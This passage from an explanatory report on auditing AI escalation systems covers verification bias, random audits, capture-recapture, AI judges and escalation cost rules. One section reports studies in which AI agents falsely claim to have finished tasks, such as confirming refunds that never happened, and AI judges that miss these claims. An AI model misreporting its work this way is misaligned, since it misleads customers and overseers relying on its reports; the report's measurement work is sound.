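Medical researchers have faced the same problem with diagnostic tests. The test corresponds to the escalation decision, and a biopsy or other definitive check corresponds to the review. Recall is called sensitivity in medicine, meaning the share of ill patients who test positive. Doctors are more likely to order the definitive check for patients who test positive, so illness among the others often goes unrecorded. In 1983, Begg and Greenes called the resulting error "verification bias" and proposed a correction.

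*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors check all 170 positives but only 10% of the 830 negatives, and find 2 of the 20 ill people the test missed. Of the 82 people found to be ill, 80 had tested positive, so sensitivity appears to be 98% when it is really 80%. Precision is 47% both among the people checked and among all 1,000.

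A company that calculated recall from its labelled cases would make a more extreme version of this mistake. If only escalated cases have labels, every known exception was escalated, so the calculated recall is 100% for both A and B.

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that unchecked patients have the disease at the same rate as checked patients with the same test result. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain and had a heart ultrasound under stress. Doctors checked 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive and found coronary artery disease in 43. They checked only 28 of the 407 who tested negative and found it in 15. The uncorrected sensitivity is 43/58, or 74%. Applying the rate of 43/50 to all the positives and 15/28 to all the negatives gives about 69 and 218 patients with the disease, so the corrected sensitivity is 69/287, or 24%.

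The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those doctors checked resemble those they didn't. That is doubtful here, since doctors may have checked the patients with negative results who looked ill for other reasons. Without this assumption, the worst-case method used above for recall gives a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%.

The correction is also unstable when the checks find few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a screening programme in which 400 of 500 people have normal scans and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if the biopsies find two cancers, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. Estimates for a good escalation system are unstable for the same reason, because it misses few exceptions.

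Even precision can be biased by how cases are chosen for review. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it stays unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not when other information about the patient plays a part. If staff with a backlog review only the escalated cases that look suspicious, they will overestimate precision.

These mistakes were common in published research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

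### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem when comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have acted on unrecorded information, such as how the defendant behaved in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes evaluations misleading.

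Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, for whom most outcomes are known. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many did among those the stricter judge released.

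A single live system applies the same threshold to every case, so reviewers never label the cases above it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of being labeled, which is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. These corrections give labeled cases extra weight to stand in for similar unlabeled ones, and there are no labeled cases above the threshold to weight.

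Missing labels are easier to recover for escalation decisions than for bail decisions. Nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, but a person can usually reopen an insurance claim that was handled automatically and work out the right answer. The labels for escalation are missing mainly because reviews cost money.

The gap also matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance, so an assessment of whether a system meets that requirement may be wrong.

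### Salesforce's steady 32%

In August, the business software company Salesforce (2026) published its Agentic Enterprise Index, with figures from February 2025 to April 2026 for firms that use Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. The index reports that escalations from AI agents to human staff are "holding steady at 32%" and that the agents consistently solved 7 out of 10 customer service chats without human help.

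These figures seem to describe the same split, since 32% and 68% add up to 100%. If "solved" means only that no person took over, A and B would both solve 68% of their cases, and B's 68% would include the 340 it got wrong. A chat can also end because the customer gives up. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that, in simulated complaints, customers tended to disengage earlier from weaker agents, often before the agent had made meaningful progress.

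The 32% figure shows that about a third of these chats reached staff, which is useful for deciding how many people to employ. It also suggests that agents didn't handle growing traffic by escalating an ever larger share of it, although the line in Salesforce's chart falls and partly recovers before it levels off. But the figure doesn't show whether the right chats reached staff or whether the others ended correctly. It also doesn't measure what happened after escalation, which is why, according to Chatrath and colleagues, an escalation rate alone can't show that a deployment is acceptable.

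A system could change from A into B over those 15 months without any change in its rate of autonomous resolutions. The steady rate therefore doesn't prove "that agents can scale without degrading the customer experience", although Salesforce says it does in another version of the index.

The cases probably changed too. The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end of the year. Salesforce also says that the share of service sessions handled by agents rose more than 170-fold, so agents must have started with less than 0.6% of them. (The August article instead describes a 170-fold rise in the number of chats.) The same 32% could therefore cover very different cases at the start and end of the period.

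The figure also depends on which customers Salesforce included, which were only businesses that had agents in production in every month of the period. This excluded firms that switched their agents off, whether after a run of bad decisions or because the agents escalated nearly everything. Excluding the first kind of firm would probably make the remaining agents look better at catching exceptions than agents in general. The effect on the escalation rate could go either way, because the first kind may have had a low rate and the second had a high one. The 32% describes firms that kept using their agents, so a business deciding whether to start can't assume it will get the same result.

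### Complaints, reopened cases and appeals

Companies learn about some missed exceptions when customers complain, cases come back or people appeal, but these signals only partly replace the missing labels.

Suppose systems A and B process insurance claims. All 50 of A's missed exceptions are wrongly refused claims. B also wrongly refuses 50 claims, but its other 290 missed exceptions are overpayments. If 40% of customers whose claims were wrongly refused complain and nobody complains about being overpaid, each system receives 20 justified complaints, so they look equally good on this measure even though B missed 290 more exceptions.

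The 20 complaints prove that each system missed at least 20 exceptions, which lowers the upper bound on recall to 96% for A (450/470) and 89% for B (160/180), though B's true recall is 32%. The lower bounds do not change, because a case without a complaint may still be wrong.

People who gain from an error have no reason to report it, and someone whose fraudulent invoice was paid has a strong reason not to. Others don't know that anything went wrong. A customer who receives 180 euros instead of 240 may assume that the policy excludes the rest. Some people know but lack the time or confidence to argue, and some move to another company instead. When the loss falls on people outside the case, such as other policyholders, they may never learn that the case existed.

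Complaints also tend to over-represent serious errors, because people may not bother to report small ones. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes a similar skew in its collection of publicly reported AI incidents, where low-severity failures are substantially under-represented because the failures that reach courts and regulators are severe by definition.

Reopened cases and repeat contacts capture some people who never make a formal complaint. But a customer may return with a new question after a correct answer, or get a wrong answer and never come back. Repeat contacts and customer ratings can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same interventions. In the Alibaba field experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* examined chats in which staff stepped in on their own initiative before the monitoring algorithm called them. Repeat contacts fell by 3.2 percentage points,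 although the statistical evidence for that drop was weak, but customer ratings also fell, by 0.524 points. The paper attributes the lower ratings to differences in communication style between the AI and the staff, not to how well they resolved the problem.

An appeal provides a better label, because somebody re-examines the case and rules on it. But only people who received an unfavourable decision have a reason to appeal, so appeals provide almost no information about wrongful approvals. The share of appeals that succeed also can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

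Expert checks can find errors that automation rates and customer satisfaction scores don't reveal. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports both measures for a live customer support agent over about five weeks after launch. Over the four full weeks, average daily automation stayed between 84.4% and 87.8%, and average satisfaction between 4.08 and 4.10. These figures don't show how often the agent made errors, but in an earlier trial, experts read a selection of conversations and found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Most of these errors were probably minor, because a separate assessment of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in only 0.7%.

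## How can missed exceptions be estimated in a live system?

System A from the previous section handled 6,800 of its 10,000 cases alone, and its log can't show how many of those were exceptions. The most dependable way to estimate the number is for people to check a random sample of those cases, as Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, does with claims to estimate its improper payments. Other methods are cheaper or faster, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to test without some random checks.

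### The audit, step by step

1. Write down what counts as an exception before anyone looks at the cases.
2. List every case the system handled alone in the period, and draw the sample from that list at random.
3. Give the checker the original documents, but hide the system's answer and its confidence.
4. Have a second person confirm each apparent miss.
5. Weight each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If staff check one case in 15, each miss they find stands for 15.
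6. Report an interval as well as the estimate.

The estimated rate of missed exceptions can vary several-fold depending on what counts as an exception. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models search 15,600 annual reports by American companies for covenant thresholds, the numerical limits that lenders set on a borrower's finances. Two other models then read a sample of the reports in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. Among the reports where all four models had found no threshold, an estimated 5.2% contained one. The estimate was about 1% when Gun counted only the plainest kind, limits that the borrower must meet at every test date.

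Checkers need the original documents because the system may have seen only part of them. In 5 of the 16 reports that all four of Gun's models missed, the threshold was outside the passages that software had selected for the models to read, so a checker who read only those passages would have missed it too.

Confirming the apparent misses takes little work, because there are few of them, and it prevents a large error. If a checker wrongly marked 0.5% of correctly handled cases as exceptions, that would add about 34 false misses to the 50 real ones across System A's 6,800 cases.

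### How many cases to check

Suppose staff check 600 of the 6,800 cases at random and find no misses. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the audit rules out only miss rates above about 0.5%, or 34 missed exceptions in 6,800 cases. If the system escalated 450 exceptions, its recall would be at least 450/484, or about 93%.

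Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no misses. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such checks in a large stream.

With 50 missed exceptions among System A's 6,800 cases, a sample of 600 would contain four or five on average and would contain none only about one time in 100.

### Checking more cases near the threshold

Errors are usually more common among cases where the system's confidence was barely high enough for it to act. An auditor can split the cases into groups, called strata, and check a larger share of the borderline ones. Suppose staff do this for System A and find eight missed exceptions.

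| | Nearest the threshold | More confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled alone | 800 | 6,000 | 6,800 |
| Cases checked | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Misses found | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight of each miss | 4 | 15 | |
| **Estimated missed exceptions** | 24 | 30 | **54** |
| Variance of the estimate | 70 | 419 | 489 |

The estimated recall is 450 / (450 + 54), or 89%, and about 0.8% of the cases the system kept were exceptions. Without the weights, eight misses in 600 checks would give an estimate of 91 missed exceptions instead of 54, because the sample overrepresents borderline cases.

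The variance for each group is *N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1), where *N* is the number of cases in the group, *n* is the number checked and *p* is the share of checked cases that were misses. The variances sum to 489, so the standard error is 22.1. The usual 95% interval is 54 ± 1.96 × 22.1, or 11 to 97 missed exceptions, which puts recall between 82% and 98%.

The confident cases account for 86% of the estimate's variance because staff found only two misses among them. With one miss the estimate would be 39, and with three it would be 69. If the miss rates stayed the same, checking another 400 confident cases would narrow the interval to 22–86, while checking another 400 borderline cases would narrow it only to 14–94.

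A symmetrical interval is also a poor approximation with so few misses. Gun used the Korn–Graubard interval, which allows for the skew. For System A, it gives a range of about 20 to 118 missed exceptions and a recall of 79% to 96%.

Splitting the cases gained little precision here. A plain random sample of 600 would have given a margin of error of about 46 cases instead of 43. But checking only the borderline cases would be a serious mistake, because it would leave out the group with more than half of the estimated misses. In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) found a related problem when retraining models on human labels. If people labelled only the cases the model was least sure of, the model could remain overconfident and keep accepting some of its errors.

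*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature survey, used the stratified method to check its own screening. A second reader checked 122 of the 591 papers that remained excluded, with at least two from each of 41 categories. Seven of the 122 belonged in the survey, a raw error rate of 5.7%. The weighted rate was 4.5%, with an interval of 0.7% to 8.4%, which implied about 21 more eligible papers among those the second reader had not checked. Recall was still about 98.6% because the survey had already included 1,522 papers.

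### Waiting for outcomes and planting test cases

The main alternatives to a purely human audit each need a different assumption.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Waiting for outcomes | Every error comes to light, and someone traces it to the case |
| Planted test cases | The planted exceptions are as hard to catch as the real ones |
| A second system in parallel | The two systems do not make the same mistakes |
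| Two reviewers with capture-recapture | Each reviewer is equally likely to find a miss whether or not the other found it |
| Prediction-powered inference | People label a random sample correctly, and nobody tuned the machine labels on that sample |

Outcomes take no extra work to produce, but they often arrive late. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed AI agents. For the AI agents used in insurance, it became clear whether a result was correct only through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. As with complaints, some errors never come to light.

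Testers can estimate recall quickly by planting known exceptions in the stream and counting how many the system escalates. If System A escalated 90 of 100 planted exceptions, its recall on them would be 90%, with an interval of about 83% to 94%. That interval is narrower than the one from 600 random checks, but it applies only to exceptions like the planted ones. The controller in the healthcare benchmark, which missed every paraphrase, would have shown perfect recall if a tester had planted only the phrases it was written to find.

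A bad result on planted cases is easier to interpret than a good one. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of study details and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. Wrong dates should be easy to catch, so this result was enough to show that the model was a poor checker.

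### Running a second system in parallel

A company can run a second system on the same cases without letting it act, and have people review where the two disagree. Amazon does this before it updates an agent that diagnoses alarms in its warehouses, according to *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026). This works well for comparing a new version with the old one, but the reviewers never see cases where both make the same mistake.

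Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

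In Gun's study, agreement between models was a badly misleading measure of accuracy. The readers found thresholds in 16 of 220 sampled reports where all four models had found none. All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages they received or which kinds of clause they had to record. Gun also fitted a standard statistical model that estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Its estimate of the chance of a missed threshold in such a report was below 0.01%, but the true figure was around 5%.

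Disagreement was much more informative. Of 60 sampled reports on which the four models disagreed, 48 contained a threshold. An auditor could therefore treat disagreements as a separate group and check a large share of them, while randomly sampling the cases where the systems agree.

### Two reviewers and capture-recapture

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed. The method began as a way to count wild animals, and the arithmetic is the same. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks.

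In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 test conversations with a coffee brand's ordering agent. The first person marked 15 conversations as defective. The second marked nine, including eight of those 15. The simplest estimate assumes that the second person also found 8/15 of all the defective conversations, which gives a total of 9 ÷ (8/15), or about 17.

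Chapman's formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to count unreported infections, reduces the bias in small samples:

**total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1**

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. The result is 16 × 10 / 9 − 1 = 16.8, with an upper limit of about 19. Together, the reviewers marked 16 different conversations, so the estimate suggests that both missed about one.

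That estimate is probably too low. Some defects are subtle enough for both reviewers to miss, which makes the overlap look too large and the total too small. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* warns that nobody can test the independence assumption directly. False alarms have the opposite effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives an example from ecology, where a misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that no one catches again, which inflates the estimate.

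Researchers often recommend using at least three sources so that they can model the dependence between them, but this does not always work. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used several incomplete logs to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of them. In a live test, Theodoro excluded 23 runs with integrity problems, and the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state of the records. Only 18.7% of the intervals contained the true number. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

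Drawing one of the two lists as a random sample, without regard to the other, satisfies the independence condition by design, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives an estimator that counts every case the existing source found and weights only the cases that the random sample added.

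Suppose complaints have already revealed 20 of System A's missed exceptions. A random audit of 600 cases then finds five, including two of those 20. The three new ones each represent 6,800/600 = 11.3 cases, so the estimate is 20 + 3 × 11.3 = 54. Weighting all five this way would give 57, but that estimate would be more uncertain because it ignores the 20 exceptions already known.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

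Prediction-powered inference combines machine labels for every case with human labels for a random sample. The machine labels might come from an AI judge, a language model that reads each finished case and marks it as right or wrong. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be written for a miss rate as:

**miss rate = λ × judge's rate on unchecked cases + (people's rate − λ × judge's rate) on checked cases**

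The number λ sets how much weight the judge's labels receive, and at λ = 0 they receive none. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, because the human labels correct for the judge's bias.

Suppose people check 600 of System A's 6,800 cases and find five misses. The judge flagged 13 of those 600 cases, including three of the five misses. It also flagged 124 of the 6,200 unchecked cases (2%).

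| λ | Calculation | Estimated missed exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/600 = 0.83% | 57 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 2% + (5 − 2.6)/600 = 0.80% | 54 |
| 1 | 2% + (5 − 13)/600 = 0.67% | 45 |

Giving the judge's labels full weight makes the interval about 60% wider than ignoring them, because the judge's ten false alarms add more noise than its three hits remove. A weight of λ = 0.2 is close to the best choice here, but it narrows the interval by only about 6%. Roughly 80 extra human checks would achieve the same narrowing, so the judge may still be worth using if its labels are cheap.

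Poor machine labels make the estimate less precise but don't make the method invalid, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026). But if the company tunes the judge on the same cases it uses for the correction, the intervals will be too narrow. The intervals can also be unreliable when errors are rare, because the guarantees hold only for large samples. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that on a dataset of rare events, intervals from a related method contained the true value far less often than they should have. An audit with five misses may well have the same problem.

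### Can an AI judge replace the audit?

A judge can't replace the audit, because the company needs human labels to measure how often the judge is wrong. High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge catches misses. About 99.2% of the cases System A kept were handled correctly, so a judge that approved everything would agree with a perfect checker about 99.2% of the time and catch none of the misses.

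A company can try to correct the judge's count using its known error rates. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, does this:

**true miss rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (judge's recall − false alarm rate)**

When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the judge's false alarm rate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of misses and wrongly flags 1% of correct cases. If System A has 54 misses, the judge will flag about 1.63% of the cases, and the formula will give the correct count of 54. If the company assumes a false alarm rate of 1.5% instead, the formula will give 11.

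The correction fails completely when the automated check flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent had an automated gate meant to stop bad versions, but in one batch of 100 test conversations it flagged none, while people found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge did note suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect.

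A judge's verdict also depends on the information it receives. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge given only an answer did not flag it in any of three runs. It did flag the answer when it was also given the three source passages.

More information did not solve the problem in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which measured false success on two benchmarks. A false success occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. In simulated customer service, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In personal-app tasks, which used older models, they made up 67% to 89% of failures with an explicit claim about the outcome. Of all 9,876 customer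 service runs, including those that succeeded, about 6% were false successes.

Five AI judges tried to separate false successes from real ones in the customer service runs. The best combination of judge and prompt reached an AUROC of only 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification didn't raise that maximum. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had done the work. Simple detectors trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data.

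Advani also compared what share of false successes each method would find if people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious. The detector found 72%, and the best judge found 13%. Advani reports that the detector found four to eight times as many across different amounts of review.

That advantage is overstated, because the published figures imply that the detector and the judge were tested on very different mixes of cases. Half of the runs the detector flagged were false successes, as were 58% of those the judge flagged. Given the reported recall, false successes must have made up about 7% of the detector's test cases and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of cases are false successes, even a perfect judge can find only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of cases. The detector's AUROC, which does not depend on the mix, is still clearly higher. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025,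 so current ones may do better.

The detectors need labelled examples from the work they will monitor. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. At System A's miss rate, it would take over 6,000 random checks to find 50 misses, so most of the examples would have to come from complaints or other sources.

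A detector or judge is still useful for choosing which cases staff check first. To estimate the total number of misses, staff would also have to check a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

### What companies do

Many teams already combine AI judges with human checks. Pan and colleagues collected data from teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated a deployed agent, 74% used human checks and 52% used AI judges. Of the 20 teams interviewed, seven used judges on live work, and every team that used judges also had people review some of the output.

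Typically, a judge scores its confidence in each final response. The system accepts responses above a threshold and sends the rest to human experts. The experts also check a fixed share of the high-confidence responses, for example 5%, and developers use the findings to update the agent's prompts and settings. If staff choose those responses at random and record how many they checked, they can also use these reviews to estimate missed exceptions.

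A 5% sample reveals more when the system handles more cases. For System A, it would mean 340 checks. If reviewers found no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.9%, or 60 missed exceptions, and recall would be at least 88%. A system that handled only 1,000 cases alone would get 50 checks, and even if reviewers found no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. A company with so few cases could check a larger share, or pool audits from several months if neither the system nor its work had changed.

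## How can one tell whether an escalation was worth making?

Random audits of the cases a system kept can estimate how many exceptions it missed. The escalated cases need a separate test, because sending an exception to a person achieves nothing if the person also gets it wrong. Even when the person does better than the system would have, the improvement may be worth less than the review costs.

### The cost rule with a fallible reviewer

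Chow's rule assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are right with probability *h*, escalating costs *c* + (1 − *h*) × *w* on average instead of *c*, where *c* is still the cost of a review and *w* the cost of an error. The cost of acting stays the same, so escalating costs less on average when the system's probability of being right, *p*, is below ***h* − *c*/*w***.

In the earlier example of a 10 dollar review and a 200 dollar error, *c*/*w* is 0.05, so the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time. Suppose the system has a 0.90 chance of deciding a claim correctly. Under the old threshold, it would escalate the claim to a reviewer who is no more likely to be right, so the company would pay 10 dollars and still expect to lose 20 dollars to error.

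The expected net benefit of an escalation is (*h* − *p*) × *w* − *c*. At *p* = 0.60 and *h* = 0.90, it is 50 dollars. When a law or a customer's request requires an escalation, the net benefit doesn't have to be positive.

### Why the reviewer success rate varies

Suppose the system has a 0.80 chance of being right on each of two claims. One is missing a page of the vet's invoice, which a reviewer can get by phoning the practice, so *h* is 0.98. The other depends on an ambiguous clause in the policy, and the reviewer has only the same wording to go on, so *h* is 0.82. The thresholds are 0.93 and 0.77. The system's 0.80 is below the first and above the second, so only the claim with the missing page is worth escalating.

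In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out the rule that, when reviews are free, a case should be escalated if the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. They proved that whatever decides whether to escalate must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each is better. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. A doctor who has treated a patient for years may have such information.

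The hardest cases for a system are often hard for people too, so *h* may fall along with *p*. The average success rate on escalated cases therefore depends on the threshold. It can change, for example, when a company that escalates its 100 least certain cases raises the threshold to add 100 more.

| | First 100 cases | Next 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| System would be right | 50 | 90 |
| Reviewer is right | 80 | 92 |
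| Errors avoided | 30 | 2 |
| Value of avoiding them | 6,000 dollars | 400 dollars |
| Cost of review | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The change raises the reviewers' average success rate from 80% to 86% but loses 600 dollars. The extra work may also make reviewers less careful with the first 100. READY avoids these complications because the evaluator specifies the reviewer success rate as an input.

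A reviewer can also contribute real knowledge without affecting the decision. If an insurer pays every claim that is more likely than not to be valid, a reviewer who corrects a claim's estimated chance of being valid from 95% to 80% improves the estimate, but the insurer still pays. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from changing the action.

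One study statistically combined five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays with an image model's probabilities, then examined the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most. When a false alarm was treated as equally bad as a missed finding, the reading had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2% of those cases. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad, the figure rose to 97.4%, because the readings rarely raised the probability of disease above 5/6, the new threshold for acting on it. The radiologists' knowledge was the same in both calculations. A company that escalates the cases where its reviewers and the system disagree most may therefore waste much of the reviewers' time.

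### The system's missing answer

To calculate the benefit of escalation, a company needs to know how often the system would have been right on the escalated cases. Suppose reviewers decide 90 of 100 such cases correctly. The reviews avoided 30 errors if the system would have decided 60 correctly, but only two if it would have decided 88 correctly. If the system escalates cases without recording its own answers, the company can't tell from the log how many errors the reviews avoided.

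The company also needs to establish the right answers independently of its reviewers. If it treats each reviewer's decision as correct, the reviewer success rate is 100% by definition, and every disagreement counts as a mistake by the system. Someone other than the original reviewer has to check at least a random sample of the escalated cases.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats the withheld answers as missing data. It defines a system's counterfactual score as its expected performance if it had to answer every case. The first three rows below come from one of the paper's simulations, and the last row follows from those three.

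| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55% | 62% |
| Accuracy on cases it answered | 86% | 81% |
| Accuracy if it had to answer every case | 86% | 74% |
| Implied accuracy on cases it withheld | 86% | 63% |

Y's accuracy on the cases it withheld is (0.74 − 0.62 × 0.81) / 0.38, or about 63%. A reviewer who was right 85% of the time would improve accuracy on those cases by about 22 percentage points, but would not improve it on the cases X withheld.

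In the simulation, the researchers knew the withheld answers. To estimate the score without knowing them, an evaluator needs test cases that the system was not trained on, and the system must have some chance of answering each one. If it always withholds its answer on certain cases, the data will be the same no matter how bad those answers are.

The estimation method first uses the answered cases to predict how well the system would do on every case. It then corrects those predictions with the actual results, weighting each answered case by the inverse of its chance of being answered, as in a stratified audit. When flexible machine learning models made the predictions, the 95% intervals missed the true difference between X and Y in about 5% of 1,000 simulated runs, as they should, but they missed it in every run when simple linear models were used.

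A fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because the system never answers cases below it. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require vendors to supply a system that has at least an agreed minimum chance of answering any case. In live use, that system would sometimes act on cases it should have escalated. A company that runs its own system can instead record the system's provisional answer to each escalated case without acting on it. Both approaches measure only the system's accuracy, so the company still has to measure the reviewers' accuracy.

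### Comparing both answers on escalated cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, distinguish two settings according to which answers are available. In the more favourable one, the evaluator has both the system's answer and the person's answer for every escalated case, and knows the right answer. The effect of each escalation is then +1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the system was right, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these gives:

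**effect of escalation = reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases − system's accuracy on the same cases**

Multiplying this effect by the escalation rate gives the change in accuracy across all cases. In a test on hate speech detection, the effect was 1.9 percentage points when people judged every text. When the system chose about a tenth of the texts to escalate, the effect was 29.5 points, which raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, more than having people judge every text.

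Escalation was less useful for classifying galaxies. When the system escalated more than 30% of images, the estimated effect was negative, meaning people did worse than the model would have. At escalation rates of 10% and 20%, the estimates were positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The method can also estimate the effect for particular groups. Escalating 20% of chest X-rays raised accuracy on those X-rays by 20.9 points overall and by 26.2 points for men. The estimates for women were smaller and not distinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that only men benefited, but there may have been too few women's X-rays to detect a smaller benefit.

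This comparison can't show whether the system should have escalated more, because nobody reviewed the cases it kept. The system's answer for an escalated case can also be hard to obtain. For example, an agent that stops halfway through a refund has no finished answer to record, and letting it continue could issue the refund.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

In Palomba and colleagues' other setting, the evaluator has only the person's answer for escalated cases and only the system's answer for the rest. The evaluator can still use what economists call a regression discontinuity design, comparing cases just below the confidence threshold with cases just above it. Those cases should be almost equally difficult, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of having a person decide.

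Suppose checks show that reviewers are right on 92% of cases just below the threshold and the system is right on 86% of cases just above it, so the estimated effect is 6 points. Under the cost rule, *h* − *p* equals *c*/*w* at the best threshold. That is 5 points in the running example, so this threshold is about right. A much larger effect would mean the system should escalate more, and a much smaller one would mean it should escalate less. Palomba and colleagues say the effect should be near zero at the best threshold, which is correct if reviews cost nothing.

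The estimate applies only at the threshold, so it can't show whether reviewers help with the least certain cases, which the company may care about most. If the company has used two thresholds on comparable work, it can estimate effects for the cases between them, but only with further assumptions.

The method also needs many checked cases near the threshold. Even a simple comparison of 92% with 86% would need about 420 checked cases on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Palomba and colleagues' tests on real datasets, many estimates were not statistically significant.

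The comparison between cases just above and just below the escalation threshold fails if something else also changes there. For example, if an insurer reviews all claims above 500 euros and customers find out, some may submit claims for 499 euros, so an unusual number of claims just under the limit would be a warning sign. Evaluators can also check whether cases on the two sides differ in ways that escalation couldn't have caused, or whether accuracy jumps at points where no threshold exists. Passing these tests doesn't prove the comparison is sound.

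### What the override rate measures

Many systems show the reviewer a proposed answer, and the company records how often reviewers change it. This override rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If reviewers rarely change the answer, the system may be escalating cases it could have handled, or reviewers may be copying its proposed answers. Each invented example below covers 100 escalated cases with yes-or-no answers.

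| | Accurate system, careful reviewer | Weak system, reviewer who mostly copies | Accurate system, unreliable reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's answer wrong | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Right answers overridden | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Override rate** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Errors avoided, net** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Errors remaining** | 0 | 30 | 10 |

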